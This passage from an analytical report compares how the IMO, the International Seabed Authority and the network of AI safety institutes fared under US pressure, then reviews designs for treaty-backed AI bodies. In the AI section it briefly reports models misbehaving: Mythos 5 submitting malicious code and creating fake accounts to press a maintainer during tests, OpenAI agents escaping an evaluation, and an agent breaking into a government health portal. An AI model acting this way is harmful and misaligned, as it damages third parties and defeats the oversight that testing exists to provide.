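The shipping case is one dispute, chosen because the pressure was so visible. A broader study by Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) in *International Affairs* covers 41 instances in which the first Trump administration contested an international institution. These involved 24 institutions, including both organisations and agreements. Heinkelmann-Wild examined how the administration attacked each one, when it escalated and what happened to the institution afterwards. The study captures a kind of pressure that Lenz and Schmidtke, whose result on populist governments was inconclusive, could easily have missed.

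The administration mostly just criticized institutions that the United States dominated and demanded reforms, but it escalated against those where the United States lacked influence, in some cases withdrawing. Only a minority of the institutions declined seriously or collapsed. In some cases other members filled the gap the United States left, and a few institutions grew stronger. In Heinkelmann-Wild's view, the balance between accommodating and resisting American demands depended on an institution's own staff as well as on other Western governments.

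The IMO dispute fits the finding on escalation reasonably well. After failing to stop the April vote, the United States increased the pressure by threatening other members, but it did not leave the organisation. Leaving would probably have achieved little, because other countries could still have enforced the rule against American ships in their ports. *Decoding 'America First'* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2025) sets out to predict which institutions the second Trump administration would criticise, undermine or leave. Such predictions would be of little help in judging how severely other members might be penalised for supporting an institution.

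The study found that most institutions survived, but an institution can survive while losing one of its norms. The IMO still meets, the United States still negotiates there, and the IMO's other work continues, so by most standards it would count as resilient. The study also covers only institutions that the administration contested. Those that other Western governments chose to defend may already have been in better condition, which would make those governments' leadership look more effective than it was.

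European leadership was not enough at the IMO, as Krzysztof Bolesta, Poland's deputy climate minister, concluded after the October vote (CleanTechnica, 2025). The EU could offer other governments a good argument for the framework, but it did not offer to compensate them for American tariffs, and it could not even keep Greece and Cyprus on its side.

The second Trump administration, which also rejects global rules for AI, has not treated every institution this way. Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, found that its record varies by issue and institution. The shipping campaign may be an extreme case. Wright said officials had been told the charge was certain to pass and took this as a challenge, and the State Department had recognised early that it was a fight Trump would enjoy and could win.

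## The International Seabed Authority and the mining companies

The United States can act alone on the deep seabed, whereas it could stop the shipping rules only by persuading or frightening other governments, because the decision was up to the IMO's members. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, but the United States has never joined it and has its own law for licensing American companies to mine there. Since 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, has been seeking American permits for some of the seabed those contracts cover.

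By early December 2026 nobody had begun commercial mining on the deep seabed, and the Authority had not finished the rules for it.

### A double task

Mining companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized rocks that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Vast numbers lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) makes these minerals the common heritage of humankind, so no state may claim them. The Authority has managed them since the Convention took effect in 1994. Its members are 171 states and the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

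According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority must organise mining "for the benefit of humankind as a whole", which includes sharing the proceeds, and must protect the marine environment from the harm that mining may do. These tasks conflict because there are no proceeds to share until somebody mines. UNCLOS also provides for an Enterprise, a commercial arm that would mine on behalf of all countries, but so far it has little more than an interim head and a small budget.

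The proceeds may also be small. Oceans North, a conservation group, told members in July 2026 that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from mines on land. It argued that the Authority could not compensate such countries and still have a surplus to distribute.

A Council of 36 states negotiates the mining rules and supervises the companies. Some of its seats are reserved for large consumers and exporters of the metals and for states that have invested in seabed mining. A commission of 41 experts reviews applications, and an Assembly of all members sets general policy and elects the secretary-general.

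### Why a company needs a state

A private company can apply to the Authority only if a member state sponsors it. The sponsor has to make sure the company obeys the rules. The Metals Company works through Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. NORI's contract dates from 2011 and TOML's from 2012.

Sponsorship was meant to give the Authority a government to hold responsible, but that government can also speak and vote for the company's interests. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Nauru (now listed in the Authority's records as Naoero) to another term on the Council, which supervises NORI.

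Members still have not agreed how to decide which state effectively controls a company. Some have looked to the state that regulates it, others to the state where its money and economic power are based. For a Canadian company with a Nauruan subsidiary, members could name different states depending on which approach they used.

### The two-year deadline

The norm under pressure is that commercial mining should not begin until the Authority has rules for it. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes this as a basic consensus among the members. The Authority has rules for exploring three kinds of mineral deposit but none for mining them commercially.

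However, the founding rules protect this norm poorly. A 1994 agreement lets any member whose company plans to mine ask the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider and provisionally approve an application based on the Convention's general principles, though lawyers disagree about whether it could refuse. Nauru used this provision in 2021 on behalf of NORI, without needing any other member's vote. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline.

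The voting rules make matters worse, because they make it hard to adopt mining rules and to turn down a company that applies before those rules exist. The Council has to adopt the mining rules by consensus, so one member can hold them up. But once the expert commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups.

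The Metals Company never tested this. In 2024 it said repeatedly that it would apply that year even if the rules were unfinished, as Mongabay's *Brazil's Carvalho to lead ISA following predecessor's controversial term* (2024) reported. It did not apply, and neither has any other company. A licence granted without rules would have invited lawsuits, which may have put off investors, and the company had only $6.8 million in cash at the end of 2023.

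Nauru's deadline may have sped up the drafting. By July 2025 the Council had gone through all 107 draft regulations line by line, but *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reported that the Council was still far from agreement. The Authority then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2026. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that members had not agreed on how to share the proceeds, or even on whether the rules would cover anything besides nodules. Talks resume in March 2027.

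### The American route

In March 2025, shortly before the last day of a Council meeting, delegates learned that The Metals Company's new American subsidiary, TMC USA, planned to apply under US law to mine commercially. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for seabed mining, including in international waters.

The law behind this route, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, is older than the Authority. Congress passed it in 1980 as a temporary measure while states negotiated UNCLOS. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers it, issued four exploration licences in 1984, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still holds two of them. In 1994 the other states changed the seabed part of UNCLOS to meet objections from developed countries. The United States still did not ratify UNCLOS, so the temporary law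 remained in force.

In January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit at the same time. The next day TMC USA applied for both, and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of that area overlaps with the areas covered by the NORI and TOML contracts.

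NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify this application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification means the agency considers the company capable and its plans sufficient. It is not a permit, and an environmental impact statement and another round of public comments would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). But Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, promised the first commercial permit within 12 months, as Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

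The courts could slow this down. NOAA has already certified a TMC USA application that covers only exploration, and conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They say NOAA failed to publish documents that the law required it to release.

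Other companies have followed. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, reports that at least seven have applied to NOAA since April 2025. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies have requested or already hold under US law total about half the area the Authority has assigned there in 25 years.

| | The Authority | United States |
|---|---|---|
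| Who may apply | States, and companies that a member state sponsors | US citizens and US companies |
| Who decides | Council of 36 states, after expert review | NOAA |
| Rules for commercial mining | Under negotiation | In force, revised in January 2026 |
| Applications for commercial mining | None | Several, including TMC USA's |
| Commercial permits issued | None | None |

*Position in early December 2026, compiled from Alberts and Alegría, The Legal 500 and Earth Negotiations Bulletin.*

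### Leaving without a vote

The Metals Company needed a government willing to license it and a subsidiary in that government's country, and it could leave the Authority's system without the consent of any member. Only American citizens and companies can get a US permit, but The Metals Company, which is Canadian, could qualify by setting up an American subsidiary, much as it had used subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

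The company also did not have to give up its place in the Authority. Its subsidiaries NORI and TOML kept their contracts while TMC USA applied for overlapping areas. Greenpeace told the Council that the American application drew on data the two subsidiaries had collected under those contracts. If so, the Authority's exploration system helped a company prepare to mine outside that system.

The option of getting a licence elsewhere can put pressure on a regulator before anyone uses it. When the Authority was the only practical source of licences, a government that held out for stricter rules could expect mining to wait. Now mining might go ahead under American rules, without the Authority supervising it or receiving royalties. That gives cautious governments a reason to accept weaker rules sooner.

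So far they have not done so. At the July 2026 session, Greece said that drafting the rules was "not a race against time", and the Republic of the Congo warned that working too quickly would be a historical error. But NOAA had not yet issued a commercial permit, and the pressure to compromise would be much stronger if a ship were actually mining in the Pacific.

### The companies' and Washington's case

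The companies have a reasonable complaint about delay. Members have been working on the commercial rules since 2014. In July 2026, the Authority's experts reported that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than planned, which the contractors blamed on the missing rules. Gerard Barron, The Metals Company's chief executive, said in the company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) that NORI and TOML had together spent hundreds of millions of dollars "on the promise of a fair regulatory framework".

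Several governments share this frustration. Japan called the rules a clear requirement of UNCLOS, and Uganda said they were meant to enable mining, not postpone it indefinitely. The complaint is especially strong because the rules require consensus. A state that opposes all seabed mining can hold it off by repeatedly asking for better rules, without winning a vote for a ban.

Supporters of seabed mining also say it would do less damage than mining on land and would supply metals for batteries and weapons. The American government stresses security of supply. PJ Media cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024. Nodules would reduce dependence on China only if somebody outside China built plants to process them, and The Metals Company is still looking for processing capacity.

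The United States argues that UNCLOS's mining rules are a contract among its members and cannot bind a country that never joined. On this view, seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, which states may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority's members reply that the ban on claiming the seabed now binds every state as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding. No state voted against a UN declaration of the common heritage principle in 1970. But the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026) acknowledges that no international tribunal has ever explicitly ruled that the ban is customary law, so the American position is not obviously wrong.

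### Lodge and the 2024 election

Michael Lodge led the Authority from 2016 to 2024. He pressed members to finish the mining rules, which was part of his job, but critics thought he had taken the companies' side. Thaler (2024), in *Leticia Carvalho will be the next Secretary General*, summarised complaints that Lodge had improperly shared information with mining companies and abandoned the neutrality expected of the secretariat. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, lists corporate capture among the allegations newspapers have published about the Authority.

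Lodge sought a third term in 2024. Britain does not support third terms for heads of international organisations, so Kiribati, which also had a deal with The Metals Company, nominated him instead. A New York Times investigation republished by PINA, a Pacific news service, reported a former human resources officer's complaint that Lodge had received $67,000 in excessive reimbursements. Kiribati's ambassador, Teburoro Tito, also confirmed that he had urged Lodge's opponent, the Brazilian oceanographer Leticia Carvalho, to withdraw in return for a possible senior job at the Authority. Tito said Lodge had approved the proposal.

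Lodge said he had known nothing about it and called the allegations in general "demonstrably untrue". The International Seabed Authority (2024) replied separately that independent audits had never found an improper payment, that the officer had been in dispute with it over an allowance, and that an internal investigation had found no merit in the complaint. The audits count in Lodge's favour, but the internal investigation counts for less because the UN's oversight office had sent the complaint back to the organisation Lodge ran. Tito later denied offering an exchange and described the job as a suggestion, according to Islands Business' *The future of deep sea mining hinges on a contentious election*. Each side also accused the other of offering to pay delegates' travel costs or countries' overdue fees.

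On 2 August 2024 the Assembly chose Carvalho by 79 votes to 34. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) records that members voted by secret ballot, so neither the companies nor their sponsors could see which governments had stopped supporting Lodge. The governments that opposed the United States at the IMO did not have this protection.

### What changed under Carvalho

Carvalho, who had regulated Brazil's oil industry, argued during the campaign that the Authority should approve no mining application until it had rules. She did not support a moratorium, although Brazil did. In office, she too has pressed members to finish the rules. In July 2026 she told Portuguese journalists that this was a historic chance to regulate an activity before it happens (Green Savers, *Entrevista*, 2026).

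The clearest change is her public defence of the Authority's exclusive mandate. When The Metals Company announced its American plans in March 2025, she warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In January 2026, following up on a Council decision, she wrote to 21 contractors asking whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, including their duty to accept the Authority's control. All reported no problem, and two called the request unlawful. In May she used her power over the Assembly's agenda to propose asking a tribunal about the legal consequences of mining outside UNCLOS.

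As secretary-general, Lodge never had to respond to an American application for commercial mining, so we can't know how differently he would have acted. Carvalho also went further than many members wanted. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and others said governments should lead any request to the tribunal, and Singapore complained that the draft had arrived too late to refine.

There is less evidence that Carvalho has kept her promise of greater transparency. In 2026 the Authority's Finance Committee reported large unspent programme funds in the previous year's budget and possible breaches of the limit on moving money between programmes. The Assembly asked for up-to-date lists of staff and of legal cases, after members raised 19 cases involving former employees. Some of those cases may date from Lodge's time. Carvalho replied that her staffing decisions had followed the Assembly's instructions.

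### The inquiry into NORI and TOML

In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaching their obligations. The expert commission later singled out NORI and TOML as needing attention for possible non-compliance. Both took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, saying they had received no prior notice and did not know the basis for the decision.

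On 18 July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give the companies the information they needed to respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains that this was the first time the chamber had used its power to decide a dispute of this kind. The orders are temporary and do not settle whether either company broke its contract. The Authority said the inquiry would continue, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*.

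In the same month, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years. Greenpeace called this a dangerous precedent because TMC USA was trying to mine the same area without the Authority's permission. But the commission had found that NORI met the criteria for an extension, and refusing one before the inquiry reached a conclusion could have breached the judges' orders. France, Germany and others insisted that the extension would not limit any later action against the company.

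Even so, The Metals Company has faced no consequences within the Authority for seeking an American permit. The commission has until the second part of the 2027 session to give the companies the missing information, and NOAA may have decided on TMC USA's application by then. Meanwhile, according to Keystone-SDA's *Tiefseebergbau*, the Assembly gave mining companies provisional observer status. This moves the Authority further from rules that separate it from industry.

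### Forty-six states for a pause

In mid-2024, at least 25 states wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. The number had reached 32 by the time members elected Carvalho, and 46 by the end of July 2026, a little over a quarter of the membership. These states mainly argue that nobody understands deep-sea ecosystems well enough to judge the damage from mining. Nauru objects that a moratorium has no basis in UNCLOS and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban.

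A pause goes further than the norm that rules must come first, because it could continue after the rules were complete. China and Russia oppose American mining outside the Authority, but they want the rules finished. China has more exploration contracts than any other country, so it has a commercial interest in the Authority's system as well as a legal argument for it.

States also give up little by calling for a pause while there is no mining to stop. Germany supports a pause, yet in July 2026 the Council extended a German government institute's contract to explore for nodules. The two are consistent, since exploration can provide the missing science, but a state can join the group calling for a pause without giving up its claim to a future mine.

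Members' stated support for the norm is stronger than it was in 2024. In July 2026 they unanimously backed UNCLOS and reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining beyond national waters. In practice, the norm has held only in that nobody has mined commercially. The Authority deserves limited credit for that, because nobody has yet been ready to mine and held back because it had no rules. The Metals Company is still working on its commercial collection system, and NOAA has not yet given it a permit.

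### What members could still refuse

The Authority's members cannot stop NOAA from issuing a permit, but they may be able to make one less valuable. UNCLOS forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside its system. If that means they must keep such minerals out of their ports, refineries and markets, The Metals Company could lose access to customers and processing plants in most of the world. The company has said it may use existing processing facilities overseas, so such a ban could disrupt its plans.

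It is unclear how far the duty extends, and this was one of the questions Carvalho wanted to ask the tribunal. Many governments liked the idea of asking the tribunal in principle but could not agree on the wording or timing. They left Malta to lead further work on the questions before the Assembly meets again in late July 2027. The Metals Company expects to have its American permit by the end of March.

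## The network of AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of national institutes that test frontier AI, the closest existing thing to an international body for AI safety. Unlike the Seabed Authority's members, they have no treaty to rely on when the United States acts alone. Within two years of founding the network, the members had removed the word "safety" from its name, and the United States had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

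### A forum for ten members

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety. Leading developers let the institute test new models before release, though no law required them to. The United States and several other governments then set up their own institutes, and on 20 November 2024 they met in San Francisco to launch an international network. A fact sheet from NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the American institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has not joined, so the network includes only one of the two main home states of frontier AI developers.

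The mission statement describes the network as "intended to be a forum" for technical experts. Its members wanted a common understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them. They agreed to work together on safety research, best practice for testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and sharing information with more countries. The United States became the first chair. The members planned to discuss the details of governance, structure and meeting frequency later, in San Francisco.

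These arrangements are much weaker than those of the organisations in the earlier sections. The network has no founding treaty or secretary-general, and it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or a government to act on a test result. National officials do the work, and their own governments pay them and can reassign them.

Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This is a serious problem for any body that wants to set capability thresholds, because two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed one. The test did not cover dangerous abilities. It also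 did not show whether a developer would let all the institutes test an unreleased model, because Meta had already published this one for anyone to download.

The founders also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content that people might mistake for real. About a third of it was to come from USAID, which the United States dismantled the following year.

### Three changes of name

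Britain was the first to drop "safety" from its institute's name. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its original aim had covered everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI (Jackson 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). The government now said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

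Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its agenda. The extreme risks stayed on it, though. In his letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle repeated a warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was researching loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

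In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented this as a break with censorship and regulation that officials had justified on grounds of national security. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Lutnick also told it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. This new task probably mattered more to the network than the new name, because the institute that had first chaired it was now supposed to resist some of the rules that other members might want.

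In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept all ten members, with Britain as coordinator, and the UK government confirmed the change on 9 December. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that called the change a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

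| Body | Earlier name | Current name | What it dropped or played down | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Bias and misinformation | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Safety as a stated purpose | Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
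| The network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Shared assessment and reduction of risks | Common methods for testing |

*Compiled from Jackson, NIST, the UK government and the US Commerce Department's announcement.*

### How much of the network's work changed

The network now describes its purpose more narrowly. In 2024 it was to study "AI safety risks and mitigations". The British announcement of the new name refers only to measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI. It justifies this work on the grounds that public trust helps people adopt AI, and a British minister gave Parliament the same reason in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American fact sheet of 2024 had already shown some of this emphasis on the benefits of AI, warning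 that a patchwork of rules could hamper innovation.

Practical work on testing continued and became more detailed. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed. For example, evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and estimate uncertainty. In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, for evaluators who are independent of the developer. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. It directly addresses the problem found in the 2024 test.

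The bigger change is in what the tests are meant to establish. In 2024 the members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risk. In February 2026 they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models, which are accounts of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. Participants pointed out that some tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. Leaving this question open is reasonable for a network devoted to measurement, but a body that set safety standards would need an answer, because a government cannot tell from a score alone whether a model is too dangerous to release.

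Dangerous abilities are still on the agenda. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and caused several of the incidents of 2026.

The renaming therefore accompanied a real but partial change in the members' work. They still develop methods for safety testing, but put less emphasis on deciding what the results mean for safety. It is harder to say that they abandoned a norm, because the 2024 mission statement did not commit them to testing every frontier model before release. Testing before release depended on separate, voluntary arrangements between developers and individual institutes, and in 2026 the United States showed that it could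 easily interrupt them.

### The model that Britain did not get

Until the summer of 2026, Britain had very good access to unreleased models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The American government was already tightening its control over such models. Days earlier it had issued the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch off two models. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, explained that the Commerce Department had used its power over exports of sensitive technology. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)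 called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. By July developers needed official approval for their lists of early users, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although a White House official said that companies took part voluntarily.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The company did not give AISI access. 

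ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release.

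Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and the reason remained unclear for three weeks. Some British officials suspected that American companies in general were becoming more protectionist. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

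Anthropic seems to have been following this request when it withheld Mythos 5.1, but it has not confirmed this. It did say in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access "as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

### The American case for going first

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This argument is serious because a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is dangerous until somebody has fixed those flaws, and each additional organisation with access increases the chance of a leak. The day before Politico's report, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal, according to CNA's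 *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

AISI had also had an accident during its cybersecurity tests in July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real harm resulted but called the incident serious. American officials did not cite the incident when they explained their request. It would have been a weak reason to prefer American testers, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of the company's own evaluations the same month.

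The official gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", and said the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The claim about every model is doubtful if it means that Britain always had to wait. AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, and according to Axios, the first request to restrict a model in advance came only in June. The official may have meant that the United States always tested first, which could also explain why AISI could test GPT-6 Astra.

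If the United States tests a model first, other countries can still test it before release, as long as the American review leaves them enough time. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones and also need time to repair it. An American review is also independent only of the developer, so other governments would have to trust the developer's home state, which has commercial and military reasons to want the model to succeed.

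### The reversal in October

The request was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before it became public. Burnham had told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up global principles for frontier AI, with AISI in a leading role. British officials played the matter down in public while Narayan lobbied the Americans.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, and Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access. That was only 17 days after Politico's report, but nearly six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. According to a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit, Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had got ministers and technology executives to talk.

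Lobbying probably helped, but it may not fully explain the reversal. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* pointed out that Trump's position on safety requirements seemed to be shifting more generally. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. With more control at home, the White House may have seen less need to restrict Britain. Narayan also had an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a British success.

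The reversal lets developers share models with AISI but does not oblige them to, and the institute has no legal power to demand a model. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the government answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Asked how long the American arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But the minister was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

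OpenAI, at least, appears to be cooperating closely with AISI. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. An outside tester would normally need the developer's help to switch these off. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

### Dependence on the home state

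The US government used both a legal order and informal requests to control access in 2026. A company can examine the legal basis of an order under export law and perhaps challenge it in court, but a request gives a company or a foreign government much less to challenge. Companies can refuse a request, but Anthropic had learned in June how quickly an order could follow, and a developer that wants government contracts or lenient regulation has further reasons to agree.

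Britain could reduce its dependence by building its own frontier models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford argued in July that Parliament should ask whether the country had "reliable, sovereign access" to the most advanced AI. In October Narayan argued for developing more technology in Britain, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A British model would not give AISI access to American models, whose risks it most needs to understand, but it might give Britain something to offer in return for access. Most members of the network, such as Kenya, could not afford to build a frontier model.

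### Weak rules, active ministers and the other institutes

The American request broke no rule of the network, so Britain could not invoke the network's mandate against it. The United States did not have to leave the network, win a vote or justify itself to the other members. By contrast, when Iran restricted inspectors, the IAEA could point to a safeguards agreement that remained in force. In a separate technology memorandum of September 2025, which the UK government published, Britain and the United States said they intended to use their expertise in evaluations to advance their "collective security". The memorandum created no right to test a model, and it did not prevent the request a year later.

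A stronger mandate might have given the United States more to lose by making the request. We can't tell from the dispute, because the network never had such a mandate, and if the United States had been willing to accept one, it might not have made the request.

Individual officials made more difference. Narayan's lobbying is the best evidence from AI so far for the entrepreneurial factor, but ElBaradei and Carvalho worked for all the members of their organisations, whereas Narayan is a British minister who was seeking access for a British institute. The Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit described the result as preferential access for AISI, and there is no sign that it extends to Japan, Kenya or any other member. A secretary-general asking for every member would have requested more from Washington and had less to offer than Britain, a close military ally.

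The other institutes did little to protect the word "safety". Canada and Singapore kept it in the names of their own institutes, but the network followed Britain and the United States in dropping it. This looks like the copying that DiMaggio and Powell described, except that here it spread a departure from the norm. The name changes could equally have come from a wider shift in 2025, when many governments turned their attention from safety to growth and national security. Lenz and Schmidtke's result for neighbouring organisations is open to the same doubt, and one name change by one network is too little evidence to settle it.

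The other institutes do not appear to have defended Britain publicly during the dispute either. Most had no better access to unreleased models than AISI did, so they could not have tested Mythos 5.1 in its place. The American centre was best placed to share results with Britain, but it is part of the government that had made the request.

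## Designs for protecting a frontier AI body's safety commitments

When the United States asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute, Britain had no treaty to cite. Researchers have designed several bodies that would be backed by a treaty. The designs differ widely on who could later weaken the safety rules, and some don't specify.

Early proposals rarely dealt with how to protect a body's safety commitments. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It listed as open questions whether such a body should decide by consensus or by majority, and which rules should govern changes to its mandate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contained one of the first draft treaties, which would have banned AI training above a set amount of computation.

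Most later designs also rely on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

### An agency, a chip agreement and an allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. This double mandate, to keep AI safe and to spread its benefits, copies the IAEA's and resembles the Seabed Authority's. A member that wanted weaker safety tests could appeal to the mandate to spread benefits.

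The agency would gain access in stages. At first it would check that companies had published the safety documents they promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that hide what the chips are computing, and eventually it might audit data centres. Belfield expected this to take years, since the IAEA did not agree on its model inspection rules until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

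Belfield did not specify how the agency would vote, choose its head, raise money or handle a member's departure. The plan has more detail on a separate partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield considered consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contributions, but thought all three risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield thought it more likely that the United States would decide after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. This is probably realistic, but the partnership's safety rules would then last only as long as American policy supported them.

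The agency's leverage would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

The threat to withhold chips would work best against countries that import chips and have no frontier developers, but those countries are not the main problem. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in chip production, so in principle they could put pressure on the United States. But Belfield pointed out that the East Asian producers depend on the United States for their defence. Belfield also expected the agency to start without China, and the threat will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

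### A treaty run by the safety institutes

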